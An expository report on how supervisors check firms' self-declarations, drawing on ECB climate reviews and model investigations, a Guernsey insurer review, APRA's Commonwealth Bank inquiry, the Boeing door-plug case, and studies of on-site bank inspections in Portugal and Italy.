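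Schreiner and Beyer, in *The impact of ECB Banking Supervision on climate risk and sustainable finance*, found that banks under direct ECB supervision reduced their climate risk and increased their green finance relative to smaller banks. But they measured the effect of the ECB's whole programme from 2020 onwards, not just the 2022 review. They also assumed that the programme did not affect smaller banks, although 79 of these took part in the review. If the review improved those banks too, the comparison would understate its effect.

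The ECB may have brought about some of the change before the review, just by publishing its expectations. In a Bank of Italy working paper, Aiello found that banks under direct ECB supervision moved lending towards less polluting firms after the ECB published them.

Studies of the stress test have produced mixed results. Gschossmann, Kok and De Cicco, in *Bank lending implications of climate stress tests*, found that participating banks cut lending to industries with high greenhouse gas emissions, compared with banks that did not take part. *Transparency and real effects of climate stress tests for banks* (2025) found no effect on average, but did find changes at banks that already had strong climate commitments. In *Stress Testing European Banks’ Transition Risk and Lending Behavior*, de Bandt, Nefzi and Werner (2026) found almost no average change in how far loan prices reflected a borrower's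 emissions. Banks charged polluting new customers more, but they also shifted new loans away from their more polluting existing customers, and the two changes cancelled out.

The large banks went through the stress test and the thematic review in the same year, so even these estimates may include some of the review's effect. Together, the studies make it fairly likely that the ECB's overall pressure influenced lending, but they cannot show how much the questionnaires, interviews and letters contributed.

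### A lighter review in Guernsey

A thematic review can be much smaller. In 2018 the financial regulator in Guernsey, one of the Channel Islands, examined whether insurers' annual returns were complete and accurate. It concentrated on 315 insurers that it otherwise supervised lightly, mostly by responding to problems as they arose. The annual return is one of its main sources of information about such firms.

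The Guernsey Financial Services Commission's *Insurer Annual Returns* (2018) describes a review in three stages. The regulator first sent 14 audit firms a questionnaire about how they checked insurers' returns, and 13 replied. It then asked 17 firms that prepare returns, most of which manage insurers on behalf of their owners, for their procedures. It also chose one insurer at each management company and asked for evidence that somebody had reviewed that insurer's return. Finally, it compared the returns of 32 insurers with their audited accounts, which required no visits or interviews because it already had both documents.

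Ten of the 13 auditors said they checked the main figures in the return against the audited accounts, and all 13 said they checked the balance sheet used to calculate solvency, an insurer's ability to meet its obligations. But the Guernsey Financial Services Commission found errors in the main figures of 11 of the 32 returns and in the solvency calculations of 6. Some insurers had entered their total assets instead of total equity, or had failed to convert foreign currency into sterling. One type of error passed the form's automatic checks because the insurer had left out two items that offset each other.

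The auditors may still have answered truthfully. Four of them said the final version of an online form was hard to review, so an error could have entered the return after they had checked a draft. The erroneous returns may also have come disproportionately from clients of the few auditors who did little checking. But a regulator that relied on the questionnaire alone would have had far too favourable a picture.

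The 32 insurers made up a tenth of the group but held over 70% of its assets, so the error rate may not apply to the many small insurers outside the sample.

The Guernsey Financial Services Commission acknowledged that it is hard to identify the root cause of such errors through a thematic review. It planned to write to the insurers with significant errors and require corrections, and it later issued its *Guidance Note for Licensed Insurers* on how to complete the return. It also planned to ask the management companies to certify that their controls over reporting worked, preferably with auditors involved. Without auditors, that certification would have been another self-declaration and could have been as unreliable as the earlier ones.

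### Choosing firms, evidence and publicity

Reviewing every firm takes more resources than reviewing a sample, but it lets the supervisor give each firm specific feedback. In Guernsey, the 283 insurers outside the sample could learn from the published report but did not find out whether their own returns contained errors. CGAP warns that a poorly designed sample may also give a false impression of the best and worst practices in a market, and suggests including firms of different sizes or giving priority to risky ones. The ECB compromised in 2022 by asking all the large banks the core questions and adding others where they were relevant. National authorities asked less of the smaller banks. All 79 had to explain how they assessed their exposure, but only 23 answered the questions on credit risk.

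A supervisor must also decide whether to review individual cases as well as documents. Cases take far more work, but the ECB's main finding about effectiveness depended on them. There is some evidence that more demanding exercises do not change firms' behaviour more. De Bandt and colleagues compared large banks that had to model their losses in detail for the stress test with banks that completed only the lighter parts, such as a questionnaire. The first group did not adjust its lending noticeably more. The study measured lending after a stress test, not whether banks follow their policies, so it is only weak evidence against reviewing cases. It does suggest that some of the benefit comes from the supervisor asking at all.

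The ECB published its results without naming banks, for example by plotting each one as an unlabelled dot on a chart. Anonymity makes it easier for firms to be frank and for a supervisor to publish bad results, but it removes most of the reputational pressure, because customers and investors cannot tell which firms scored poorly. The private letters replace some of this pressure by showing a bank's managers how far they are behind their competitors. Anonymity may not last in a small market because, as CGAP points out, firms there know one another well enough to guess which results belong to whom.

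### Polished answers, old findings and copied practices

Publishing expectations before sending a questionnaire makes the answers comparable, but it also tells firms which answers the supervisor wants. The banks still answered candidly in 2021, perhaps because the expectations were new, nearly every bank fell short, and the results did not automatically affect capital requirements. Firms are likely to be more guarded if a poor answer has serious consequences or would make them stand out.

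Firms also differ in how much they write. In 2021 some banks gave the ECB short answers with no supporting evidence, while others submitted large project documents. A long submission is easier to credit, so a review based only on documents may reward firms for being good at paperwork, as the Healthcare Commission's review did.

Findings can go out of date before firms receive them. The ECB's 2021 report, published in November, described the position at the end of July. A scoring scale can also go out of date, but changing it makes results harder to compare. The ECB changed its scoring method between 2021 and 2022 and warned that the two sets of results were only roughly comparable. It kept the 2022 scale for the later comparison, which made the trend clearer, but meant that a practice rated "leading" in 2024 was one that would have been leading in 2022 and might have since become ordinary.

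Another risk is that firms will treat examples of good practice as templates. In 2022 the ECB found leading practices in 25 of the 30 areas it examined and published a collection of examples. The 2026 edition draws on more than 60 banks. Elderson stresses that the examples are not binding and that a bank can comply fully without adopting any of them. The Guernsey regulator gave a similar warning, which suggests that both supervisors expected firms to copy such examples.

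A copied practice may not suit the firm that adopts it. The ECB cautioned in 2021 that its examples would not necessarily work elsewhere, and that it might have altered some or combined them with practices from other banks. So a bank could copy a practice that no bank had used in that form. Copying can also improve a firm's score for soundness without changing how its staff work, because a borrowed policy reads much like one the firm developed and uses.

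## Following up with a deep dive

A supervisor can seldom tell from documents whether a firm's staff use a policy the firm borrowed from a competitor. If the supervisor has doubts, it may follow up with a deep dive into how the staff work.

### What prompts a deep dive and how it proceeds

A comparison with odd results can prompt a deep dive. The ECB began its largest project because banks that calculated their own risk were getting different answers, and differences in their loans did not seem to explain why. An accident or scandal can also prompt one, as at Boeing and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. So can complaints from customers or staff, or a missed deadline for fixing a known problem, since a firm that keeps failing to fix a problem may not know its cause.

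The supervisor first narrows the question. The panel that examined Commonwealth Bank had little more than six months, so it left out financial risks such as bad loans and concentrated on the previous five years. It used a few recent cases to see how the bank made decisions, and did not reinvestigate every scandal.

Examiners then trace a practice from policy to outcome. They read the written rule, find out how the firm turned it into instructions and training, look at the records of what staff did, and check the result. When they find a failure at any step, they look for the root cause, the underlying problem that would make the failure recur if the firm corrected only that case. For example, if a worker skipped a required form, retraining that worker achieves little when confusing instructions lead others to skip it too.

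Finally, the supervisor compares the result with what the firm declared. It may then be able to tell whether any gap comes from dishonesty, a misread rule or managers who did not know what their staff were doing. Each calls for a different response.

### Banks' estimates of their own risk

Banks have to hold capital, which is mostly shareholders' money that can absorb losses. Regulators judge whether a bank has enough by its capital ratio:

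capital ratio = capital / risk-weighted assets

To calculate risk-weighted assets, a bank multiplies each loan by a weight that is higher for riskier loans. Regulators set the weights for many banks. Large banks can get permission to calculate their own, using internal models that estimate how likely a borrower is to default and how much the bank would lose. In effect, these banks self-report their risk, and a lower estimate lets them do the same business with less capital.

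Suppose a bank has €14 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, so its capital ratio is 14%. If a supervisor decides the model is too optimistic and raises the risk-weighted assets to €105 billion, the ratio falls to 13.3%, even though the bank hasn't lost money or made a new loan.

After the financial crisis of 2007–09, supervisors worried that banks' internal models were producing differences between banks that had little to do with risk, and the models were so complex that this was hard to judge from outside. In 2016 the ECB therefore launched a review that took more than four years. According to the ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), its teams carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, covering nearly all the models for market risk and for the risk that a trading partner defaults. There were too many models of ordinary credit risk to examine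 them all, so the ECB selected them by how much lending they covered and how well they seemed to perform. It judged performance partly from the banks' internal checks and partly from an exercise in which European regulators compared the models' results.

Every team used the same data requests and inspection techniques, so the ECB could compare what they found. The teams traced the banks' estimates back to the underlying data. To predict its losses on future defaults, for example, a bank needs to know what it lost on past ones. In every investigation of models for households and small businesses, the teams found faults in how banks had calculated those past losses. Large companies default so rarely that some banks had based their estimates on unrepresentative data.

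The review produced more than 5,800 findings, about 30% of them severe. The ECB responded with 253 formal decisions, some still in preparation when it published the report. Nearly three-quarters of the decisions limited how a bank could use a model, for instance by requiring a more cautious figure until the bank had corrected the fault. The ECB estimated that these limits, and the model changes it approved during the review, would raise the risk-weighted assets covered by the models by 12%, or about €275 billion, and lower banks' capital ratios by an average of 0.71 percentage points.

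In its press release, the ECB said that the banks held more risk than they had estimated. But the 12% increase does not show exactly how much they had understated it, because part of the increase came from approved model changes and part from precautions the ECB took where data were thin. The number of findings is also hard to interpret. The ECB acknowledged that some arose from unclear rules, different national readings of them, or draft requirements not yet in force, so a bank could have followed its national supervisor's instructions and still received a finding. The ECB concluded that banks could keep using internal models, subject to the limits.

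Other evidence suggests that unclear rules were not the whole explanation. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used data on individual loans in Germany to study what happened when banks there began to use their own models. An earlier version reported that the models predicted default rates 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual rates. This is a large error for low-risk borrowers, because if a model predicts that 1% of their loans will default and 2% do, the bank has twice as many defaults as it planned for.

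Such an error could be honest, since a model built on data from good years will look optimistic in a recession. But a recession would affect a bank's other loans too, and the 2014 version of *The limits of model-based regulation* found that loans made under the model-based approach had higher default rates than the others despite having lower risk weights. These loans also carried higher interest rates, which suggests that the banks knew they were riskier. The published paper adds that banks understated risk more when they gained more from doing so, a pattern that honest mistakes should not produce.

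The German study compared banks' predictions with what later happened, so it could show that the estimates were too low on average without anyone visiting a bank. But this method only works once enough borrowers have defaulted, and it does not show which step of a particular bank's calculation is wrong. The ECB's review teams could find the faulty step and order the bank to change it.

In a later review of the evidence, Behn and colleagues argue for relying more on simpler rules, such as a minimum ratio of capital to total assets, without risk weights. A supervisor would then have much less to verify. But such a rule treats safe and risky loans alike, so on its own it would give banks a reason to prefer risky loans, which pay more interest. Where a simple rule can achieve most of what a supervisor needs, it costs much less than 200 investigations.

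### Commonwealth Bank and 36 self-assessments

In August 2017, Australia's financial intelligence agency sued Commonwealth Bank, the country's largest financial institution, over breaches of money-laundering rules. The bank had already faced scandals over bad financial advice, fees for advice that customers never received, and an insurance policy with an outdated definition of a heart attack. Later that month, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the country's banks and insurers, announced an inquiry into the bank. It appointed a panel of three people from outside the agency, including a former APRA chairman.

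For the *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (Laker, Broadbent and Samuel, 2018), the panel and its team interviewed more than 90 current and former directors and senior staff and reviewed over 10,000 documents. They sent a survey to nearly 10,000 employees, of whom about 6,000 replied, and held discussions with around 110 managers chosen at random from several parts of the bank. The team had 13 current or former APRA staff and 15 people from a consultancy, not counting outside specialists.

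The panel found that the bank's framework for managing operational risk, the risk of loss from failures in its own processes and systems, "worked better on paper than in practice". Committees received reports, but nobody was clearly responsible for the main risks. Managers tolerated late fixes and sometimes closed problems before anyone had solved them, and this had little effect on their pay. The bank had some of the best customer satisfaction scores in the industry, yet complaints often had little influence on its decisions.

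The bank had recognised many of its shortcomings and begun to fix them before the inquiry, so the panel's main contribution was to explain why earlier fixes had not worked. The panel asked for the project plans, budgets and lists of risks for the bank's current repair programmes, but did not receive many of them. Without these documents, nobody overseeing a programme could easily tell whether it was on schedule.

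The panel traced the problems to complacency. Years of high profits had convinced people throughout the bank that it was well run. It had become slow to react to problems and poor at learning from outsiders, and staff trusted one another too much to ask awkward questions. This explanation fits the evidence, but it is harder to verify than a missing project plan. The panel knew from the start that the bank had failed, and it did not examine banks that had avoided such scandals, so it could not show that those banks were less complacent.

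APRA added A$1 billion to the bank's minimum capital requirement, as Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank's Success ‘Dulled Senses,’ APRA Inquiry Finds* (2018) reported. The bank made a legally enforceable promise to carry out the panel's 35 recommendations, and more than three years later it announced that it had completed the plan (Commonwealth Bank, 2021).

APRA also wanted to know whether other firms had the same weaknesses, but it could not repeat the inquiry at all of them. It wrote to the boards of 36 banks, insurers and pension providers and asked them to assess themselves against the panel's findings. It deliberately gave them no form to fill in, because it thought the effort each board chose to make would be informative, but it said it would look for depth, somebody challenging the firm's view of itself, and new insight.

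APRA's *Self-assessments of governance, accountability and culture* (2019) reported mixed results. Most firms went into enough depth and accepted some challenge, often from outside consultants. Some copied the inquiry's methods, including case studies and staff surveys. A small number treated the task as a formality and argued that Commonwealth Bank's problems could not apply to a firm of their size or type. Guerdon Associates' *APRA’s findings on boards’ self-assessment of governance, accountability and culture* (2019), a consultancy's reading of the report, puts the number that treated the task as a formality at six to eight.

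Almost all the firms admitted some weaknesses. But only a few discovered anything new, and most described problems that their boards already knew about and had allowed to continue. They produced long lists of planned actions without working out why the problems had arisen. Many based their conclusions about culture on a few questions in a general staff survey and did not check the answers against other evidence.

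The firms were least critical of their own leaders. Many reported a strong board and capable executives, even as they acknowledged weaknesses in most of the areas the panel had covered. They also largely denied being complacent, insular or too collegial. APRA asked whether boards and senior managers had a blind spot about their own performance. It could not be sure, because it had not investigated these firms as the panel had investigated Commonwealth Bank, and some firms may have judged their leaders correctly. But a board that has known about a weakness for years without fixing it has little basis for denying that it is complacent.

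Firms were fairly candid in their self-assessments about understaffed compliance departments and poor data, as the euro-area banks had been about their climate practices. The assessments were much less useful for identifying causes, particularly when the cause might be the board that had to approve the assessment. APRA planned to write to each board with its criticisms and said it was considering higher capital requirements for the firms with the most serious problems.

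### Boeing after the door-plug accident

On 5 January 2024, a panel came off the side of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon, leaving a hole in the cabin. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening that some airlines use for an extra emergency exit. Eight people had minor injuries. Alaska Airlines had received the aircraft about two months earlier.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, responded with a six-week audit of 737 MAX production at Boeing and at Spirit AeroSystems, which builds the fuselage. Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks and Spirit failed 7 of 13, according to New York Times figures quoted in Axios' *Boeing 737 Max production plagued by numerous problems, FAA audit finds* (2024). Boeing failed the check on the door plug. The auditors reportedly found that some instructions to mechanics were "vague and unclear" and that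 some technicians did not seem to know the processes they worked on (Bovenizer, *FAA's 737 MAX audit fails more than a third of Boeing processes*, 2024).

The FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024) confirms failures in manufacturing control, parts handling and storage, and the control of finished products. The agency did not release further details because of a continuing investigation. Outsiders don't know how the agency chose the 89 checks, so they cannot treat 37% as the failure rate for the whole factory. The 737's final assembly alone involves more than 2,400 processes.

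The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate manufacturers, published a much more detailed account. Its *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) is a good example of how to trace one practice from a written rule to its outcome.

In September 2023, workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, needed to replace five damaged rivets beside the door plug. A contractor recorded the job as done, but Boeing's inspectors found that somebody had only painted over the rivets. Workers would have to remove four bolts and open the plug to reach the rivets. Boeing's rules required them to create a removal record first, which would have listed the steps for putting everything back and the inspections needed afterwards. Someone noted in a work log on 17 September that any removal would need this record.

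By the next morning somebody had opened the plug, but there was no record of it. The employee with the most experience of the task was on leave. By the evening of 19 September somebody had closed the plug again without the bolts, and no inspector checked it because there was no record to prompt an inspection. Workers then installed the cabin wall over it. The inspector who gave final approval for the rivet job confirmed that the earlier steps had signatures but did not look at the aircraft.

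Investigators never found out who closed the plug, but disciplining that person would not have solved the problem. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's instruction on removing parts was too long and unclear to use easily, and that Boeing had not trained workers well enough to follow it. Problems with the instruction went back at least ten years, and Boeing had made several corrections, which the FAA accepted, without fixing them.

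### What routine oversight had missed

The FAA completed more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in the three financial years to 2023, though its own rules required only 54. *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), by the Office of Inspector General, the US Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, explains why these audits achieved so little.

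Inspectors largely decided for themselves what to examine, and a senior official said new inspectors tended to choose processes they already knew. Inspectors usually worked the first shift from Monday to Friday, so they could not see tasks Boeing carried out at other times. The FAA's database recorded a process only if an inspector had found something wrong with it, so the agency could not tell which processes nobody had ever audited.

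The audits also treated each problem separately. Over the three years, inspectors recorded 107 inspection and testing violations at the 737 factory and classified only 3 as systemic. They classified a fault in work instructions as isolated, although Boeing used the same instructions on every aircraft. The FAA did not require Boeing to look for the root cause of an isolated problem. The FAA also had no easy way to search its reports for repeated failures. This was the difficulty more than concealment, since Boeing itself had disclosed about 63% of the nearly 1,100 recorded violations.

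When Boeing did have to give a root cause, the FAA sometimes accepted one that explained very little. At least three times, it approved an answer that blamed "institutionalized inertia" in the mindset of a supplier's programme, then accepted changes to the inspection process that did not address that mindset.

Some basic evidence had never been requested. Before making a part in quantity, a manufacturer is supposed to inspect one from the first production run to confirm that its process can meet the design. For the larger Boeing 787, only one of seven fuselage sections had a complete inspection of this kind, and it was also the only section with no reported manufacturing errors. One supplier did its first such inspection on the 534th section it made. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that neither Boeing nor the FAA had realised how many of these inspections were missing or failed.

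The FAA also delegates some aircraft inspections to Boeing employees. In 2019, after two fatal crashes, it took back the final inspection of each 737 MAX. In August 2023, FAA officials asked to return this task to Boeing, and the official who drafted the request said that quality was steadily improving. But the inspector general analysed the FAA's own inspection data and found that the average number of problems per aircraft had risen by 0.091 a month since December 2020, or nearly three in total. The officials also did not know that colleagues were investigating complaints that Boeing had pressured the employees who did delegated inspections.

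However, delegation cannot explain why the missing bolts went unnoticed. The FAA had not yet approved the request when Boeing delivered the Alaska Airlines aircraft, so the agency was still issuing the certificates for these aircraft itself. By then, the cabin wall had covered the plug for weeks. A more independent inspector at the end of the production line would have had the same difficulty seeing behind the wall.

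### Cost, timing and reach

These cases are good evidence that a deep dive can find causes that firms leave out of their declarations. A questionnaire could have established that Boeing had a rule about removal records, but not that workers found the rule confusing. Commonwealth Bank could have listed its risk committees accurately without revealing that nobody was responsible for the risks.

Deep dives take considerable time and staff. The ECB spent more than four years reviewing models and still had to leave many out. APRA's inquiry occupied nearly 30 people for about six months and covered part of one bank's work.

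Deep dives also tend to come late. Commonwealth Bank's scandals went back to 2008, and the ECB began its review of models almost a decade after the start of the financial crisis. An earlier start may not be enough. After complaints about Boeing and a request from Congress, the inspector general began auditing the FAA in July 2022, 18 months before the accident, but did not finish until August 2024. A supervisor that sees a serious risk may therefore have to act on partial results, as the ECB did when it required cautious figures from banks before they had repaired their models.

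The results are also weak evidence about other firms, because supervisors choose deep-dive subjects that look suspicious. The failures at Renton reveal little about Boeing's competitors. Even the ECB's 12% may not apply to the credit models it left out, since it chose models partly for their doubtful performance. The ECB dealt with this problem better than APRA did, by using the same methods at 65 banks, but few supervisors have the resources to do that. It would take fewer resources to check a few other firms, chosen at random, for one specific failure that a deep dive has uncovered, such as missing removal records.

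## Inspecting on site

A supervisor cannot tell from documents whether workers at other factories also skip removal records, because unrecorded jobs don't appear in the files. Somebody has to compare the records with the work, which inspectors can do on site.

In its annual report for 2025, the ECB counted 163 on-site inspections and 77 investigations of banks' internal models, most of which also take place on site. Together they led to almost 63% of the corrective measures it gave banks that year. The share may be this high partly because inspectors tend to go where supervisors already expect problems.

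### An inspection from start to finish

Under the ECB's *Guide to on-site inspections and internal model investigations* (2018), the head of the inspection team and the bank's regular supervisors prepare a memo that states the reasons for the inspection, its scope and its goals. The scope can change later if necessary.

Banks are easier to compare when their inspections have the same scope. In 2021 and 2022 the ECB inspected 22 banks' lending on offices, shops and other commercial property. Jo, Demartis and Palligkinis (2026) explain in *Effectiveness of supervisory activities in mitigating banks' commercial real estate risk* that every team followed the same work programme, which ran from granting loans to valuing the buildings that secured them and setting aside money for losses.

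Members of the group that supervises the bank from day to day can join the inspection but cannot lead it. Somebody who has accepted a bank's practices for years may be reluctant to find fault with them. National authorities supply most of the inspectors, and the ECB can add outside consultants, who must sign confidentiality agreements.

The ECB normally tells the bank about an inspection a few weeks in advance, and at least five working days before the opening meeting. The team then sends its first request for information, usually for the organisation chart, the written procedures and data such as a list of loans. It also asks for a lockable room near the staff it will inspect. At the opening meeting, the head of the team explains the plan to the bank's management, including the board member responsible for the subject. Jo and colleagues note that some banks begin correcting weaknesses straight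 after this meeting, well before they receive a report.

The inspectors then test whether staff work as the documents describe. Suppose a bank's policy requires a yearly reappraisal, by an independent valuer, of every office building that secures a large loan. The head of lending can explain the policy, but the employees who order the valuations know what happens when a valuer is late or a client objects. Inspectors therefore interview people at several levels, and it helps to ask each person separately about the same recent case. The ECB's inspectors may question anyone at the bank. They can ask the bank to appoint a contact person to arrange meetings, but they may approach employees directly and meet them without that person. At least two inspectors attend any important interview.

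In a walk-through, inspectors follow a process from start to finish to check that the bank really applies it. In the example, they could choose one loan and ask an employee to show how the system flags that a valuation is due, how the bank picks the valuer, who reviews the result and what changes if the building has lost value. A live case usually reveals more than a prepared presentation because the employee has to deal with whatever the case contains. It can also expose gaps between departments, such as a valuation that nobody passes on to the people who estimate losses. In the property inspections of 2021 and 2022, inspectors often found valuations that did not match market conditions and banks that did too little to rotate and oversee their valuers.

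A walk-through of one loan shows how the process can work, but not how often it does. To find that out, inspectors read a sample of files, and they need to know that the list they sample from is complete. A bank that extracts the list itself can leave out awkward loans, by mistake or on purpose. The ECB's inspectors therefore get read-only access to the bank's systems so they can search the data themselves. They must not accept access that would let them change anything, so nobody can later accuse them of altering the evidence. If a system is too complicated for outsiders, inspectors can watch an employee run the query and then compare the total with the accounts. They can also recalculate figures, or ask the other party to a transaction to confirm it.

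Inspectors must not give advice or personal opinions during the inspection, because a bank could later cite a casual remark to defend a weak practice.

The team grades each finding from F1 (low impact) to F4 (very high impact). The grade depends on how much the weakness affects, or could affect, the bank's finances, capital, governance or risk control. Before the bank sees the draft report, other ECB staff and the national authority check it for consistency, which should help similar weaknesses get similar grades at different banks.

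The head of the team presents the draft at an exit meeting, and the bank has two weeks to comment in writing. It uses a form with three columns, for the disputed passage, the bank's comment and the reply from the head of the team. The completed form is annexed to the final report so that later readers can see what was disputed and how the inspectors replied. The right to comment helps catch factual errors, but a bank can also use it to haggle over wording. The guide allows inspectors to discuss preliminary findings with staff during the fieldwork, which can reduce such disputes.

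After the final report, the regular supervisors usually send the bank a letter of recommendations. For more serious matters, the ECB can issue a binding decision.

ECB on-site inspections are slow. *More risk-focused and effective on-site investigations* (Mercier, Ripoll Sánchez and Kostribova, 2026) reports that the average time from opening meeting to final report fell from 33 weeks in 2025 to 29 weeks in 2026. Fieldwork typically takes 4 to 16 weeks, so even with 16 weeks of fieldwork, an average inspection would need another 13 to write, check and discuss the report. A bank can change a good deal in that time. The ECB has shortened its reports by about 20% and plans to use short, narrowly focused inspections more often.

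### Whether to give notice

Advance notice lets a firm collect documents and make the right people available, which saves the inspectors time. It also lets the firm change what the inspectors will see. This does little harm if the evidence is hard to change quickly, such as years of loan records, but a lot if the inspectors want to see how people normally work. The ECB can arrive unannounced when notice would undermine the inspection, and does so in response to incidents that need immediate action.

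Banks also adjust what they own when they know a review is coming. *Stressed Banks?* examines the ECB's asset quality review, a very large check of what banks' loans and investments were worth. After the ECB announced the review, banks reduced their holdings of riskier securities, then bought riskier securities again once it was over. They did not go back to riskier lending, so the review had some lasting effect. But a supervisor who looked only at the banks' securities during the review would have thought them more cautious than they normally were.

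A supervisor can announce a visit and still keep some control over the evidence. *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending* (Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues, 2023) describes an inspection in Portugal that began in July 2012 but covered only loans granted up to June. A cut-off date like this prevents a bank from changing which loans are eligible for inspection once the inspectors have arrived, although the bank may still improve the paperwork. Inspectors can also wait until they arrive to choose which site, shift or case to examine.

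### Visiting and resident inspectors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has resident inspectors with offices at nuclear power plants. Unlike visiting inspectors, they can see how a plant runs on an ordinary day and follow a problem as it develops. They also get to know the plant's equipment and which employees understand it best. A firm might be able to make its practices look good during a week-long visit, but it would struggle to keep that up for months.

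Permanent inspectors are expensive, so they are practical only where there are few sites and an accident would be very damaging, as with the roughly 54 nuclear power plants in the United States. Keeping inspectors on site also suits nuclear power because much of the risk lies in physical equipment and in what people do with it. At a bank, most of the evidence is electronic, and regulators differ over whether they need to be in the building. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency stations staff permanently at large banks, while British regulators tend not to. Proposals to station evaluators inside AI companies raise the same question of whether they need to be on site.

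### Generalists and specialists

Generalist inspectors can check that a procedure exists and that the right people signed the forms, but they may not be able to tell whether a technical explanation makes sense. At Mid Staffordshire, the investigation that uncovered the dangerous care included outside experts, unlike the brief visit that had missed it.

Specialist inspectors cost more than generalists, and many have worked in the industry they inspect or hope to work there later. Supervisors often combine specialists and generalists, or hire experts for a single inspection. In the Portuguese inspections, 58 central bank employees worked with 289 external auditors. The auditors let the central bank examine far more loans than its own staff could have, but the bank had to make sure they all applied the same standards.

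### Fixed intervals and triggers

If a supervisor inspects at fixed intervals, no firm goes unvisited for long, but firms can prepare, and a safe firm takes up as much time as a dangerous one. A supervisor can instead wait for a trigger, such as an accident, a complaint or a major change at the firm. Each visit then has a good reason, but the supervisor may arrive too late or never hear about the trigger. The ECB combines the two approaches by planning its inspections at least once a year and adding others after incidents.

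Automatic triggers can use up inspectors' time on minor matters. The ECB will no longer automatically investigate on site when a bank makes a significant change to its internal model, according to Zawya's *ECB to speed up approval of banks' capital risk model changes*. If the new model produces lower risk weights, the bank can start using it quickly, but the ECB caps the capital benefit until it has assessed the model on site. The cap gives a bank that expects to benefit a reason to want the inspection.

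### Inspections and lending to failing firms

Banks sometimes keep lending to firms that are unlikely to recover, because admitting that a borrower has failed would mean recording a loss. Economists call this zombie lending. It is difficult to detect off site because a borrower can use a new loan to keep up payments on the old one.

In 2012 and 2013, during Portugal's international bailout, inspectors examined corporate loans at the country's eight largest banking groups. The 2012 inspection focused on construction, property and closely related industries, and the 2013 one covered nearly all corporate lending. The inspectors went through files one by one, talked to loan officers and could contact or visit borrowers. They chose most of the borrowers at random and extrapolated the results to the rest of each bank's loans. They concluded that the banks needed to set aside nearly €2 billion more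 for losses, about 2% of the lending they had examined. The work took 153,000 hours and may have cost around €10 million.

Bonfim and colleagues studied what the banks did next. They counted a firm as a zombie if its debts exceeded its assets, and measured how often its bank increased its lending to it. A simple comparison of lending before and after the inspection would have been misleading, because the economy was changing and every bank might have become more careful. So they calculated:

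effect = (change for zombies − change for other firms) at inspected banks − (change for zombies − change for other firms) at uninspected banks

Suppose inspected banks become 3 percentage points less likely to increase lending to zombie firms and 1 point more likely to increase lending to other firms, a difference of −4 points. If the corresponding difference at uninspected banks is −0.3 points, the effect of inspection is −3.7 points.

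The study found an effect of this size after the 2013 inspection. Banks normally increased their lending to a given zombie firm in about 18% of quarters, so this was a reduction of one-fifth. The analysis used firms that borrowed from at least two banks, so it could compare how different banks treated the same firm at the same time. One weakness is that the inspected banks were the largest in the country, but the effect was somewhat larger when the study compared only the four smallest inspected banks with the four largest uninspected ones.

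After the 2012 inspection, banks reduced zombie lending only in the industries that the inspectors had examined, although the inspectors had not told them to stop lending to any particular firm. If the banks had become more afraid of their supervisor, they would probably have been more careful in every industry. Bonfim and colleagues conclude that banks stopped supporting zombie firms because they had already been forced to recognise the losses and no longer gained by hiding them.

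They contrast this with research by Blattner and others, who found that higher capital requirements in Portugal did not reduce zombie lending. The requirements made losses more costly to banks, which gave banks a stronger reason to hide them. A stricter rule can therefore make self-reported figures less reliable if nobody checks them.

The share of zombie firms that defaulted within a year of the inspection was one to two percentage points higher. But in industries more exposed to the inspections, more new firms started up and average productivity rose.

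*The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2020) found similar behaviour in Italy, where inspectors arrived unexpectedly at banks chosen almost at random. Inspected banks became more likely to reclassify loans as non-performing, meaning broadly that the borrower is not expected to repay in full. An inspection does not make borrowers less able to repay, so this suggests that the banks had been under-reporting bad loans. The inspected banks lent less for a time, and then relatively more to productive firms.

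### Inspections compared with desk reviews

The ECB's work on commercial property allows a rare comparison between inspections and thematic reviews. Besides the 22 banks it inspected, it examined 15 others from the desk, in what it calls a targeted review. Another 44 banks had neither. Jo and colleagues compared the groups by their coverage ratio:

coverage ratio = money set aside for losses / loans that have gone bad

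A bank with €100 million of bad property loans and €60 million set aside has a ratio of 60%. After an inspection, the ratio was about 12 to 15 percentage points higher than if the bank had followed the trend at the 44 untouched banks, and the difference lasted at least two years. After a desk review, the ratio rose at once, but the effect disappeared after two quarters, and on average it was too small to distinguish from zero.

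Desk reviews may still be useful. Their recommendations were more often about governance and strategy, which may take longer to affect the coverage ratio or never affect it. Inspected banks also received about 14 instructions each, compared with 5 at the reviewed banks. Some of the increase in the coverage ratio may have come from banks setting aside money because inspectors told them to, without becoming more careful in future.

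The ECB did not choose the banks at random, and Jo and colleagues describe their results as associations, not causal effects. The estimate for inspections became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for differences between the banks. Property prices were also falling, and the inspected banks mostly kept their coverage steady while it declined at other banks. The results fit the view that inspections have deeper and more lasting effects, but they are weaker evidence than the Portuguese and Italian studies.

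### When most of the examiners left

In the 1980s an American regulator of savings institutions, which took deposits and mainly made home loans, moved one of its district offices from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. Thirty-seven of the 48 supervision staff resigned instead of moving, according to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*, and only two field agents remained to cover almost 500 institutions. In 1986 the regulator brought in 250 staff from other districts for six weeks of intensive examinations.

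Kandrac and Schlusche (2017), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, compared these institutions with others that followed the same rules but still had their examiners. The institutions with little supervision took much more risk, and the additional risk-taking stopped after the outside examiners arrived. In the version published in 2021, Kandrac and Schlusche report that these less supervised institutions made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital. They were also more likely to fail, and their failures cost more, partly because the regulator took longer to close insolvent institutions.

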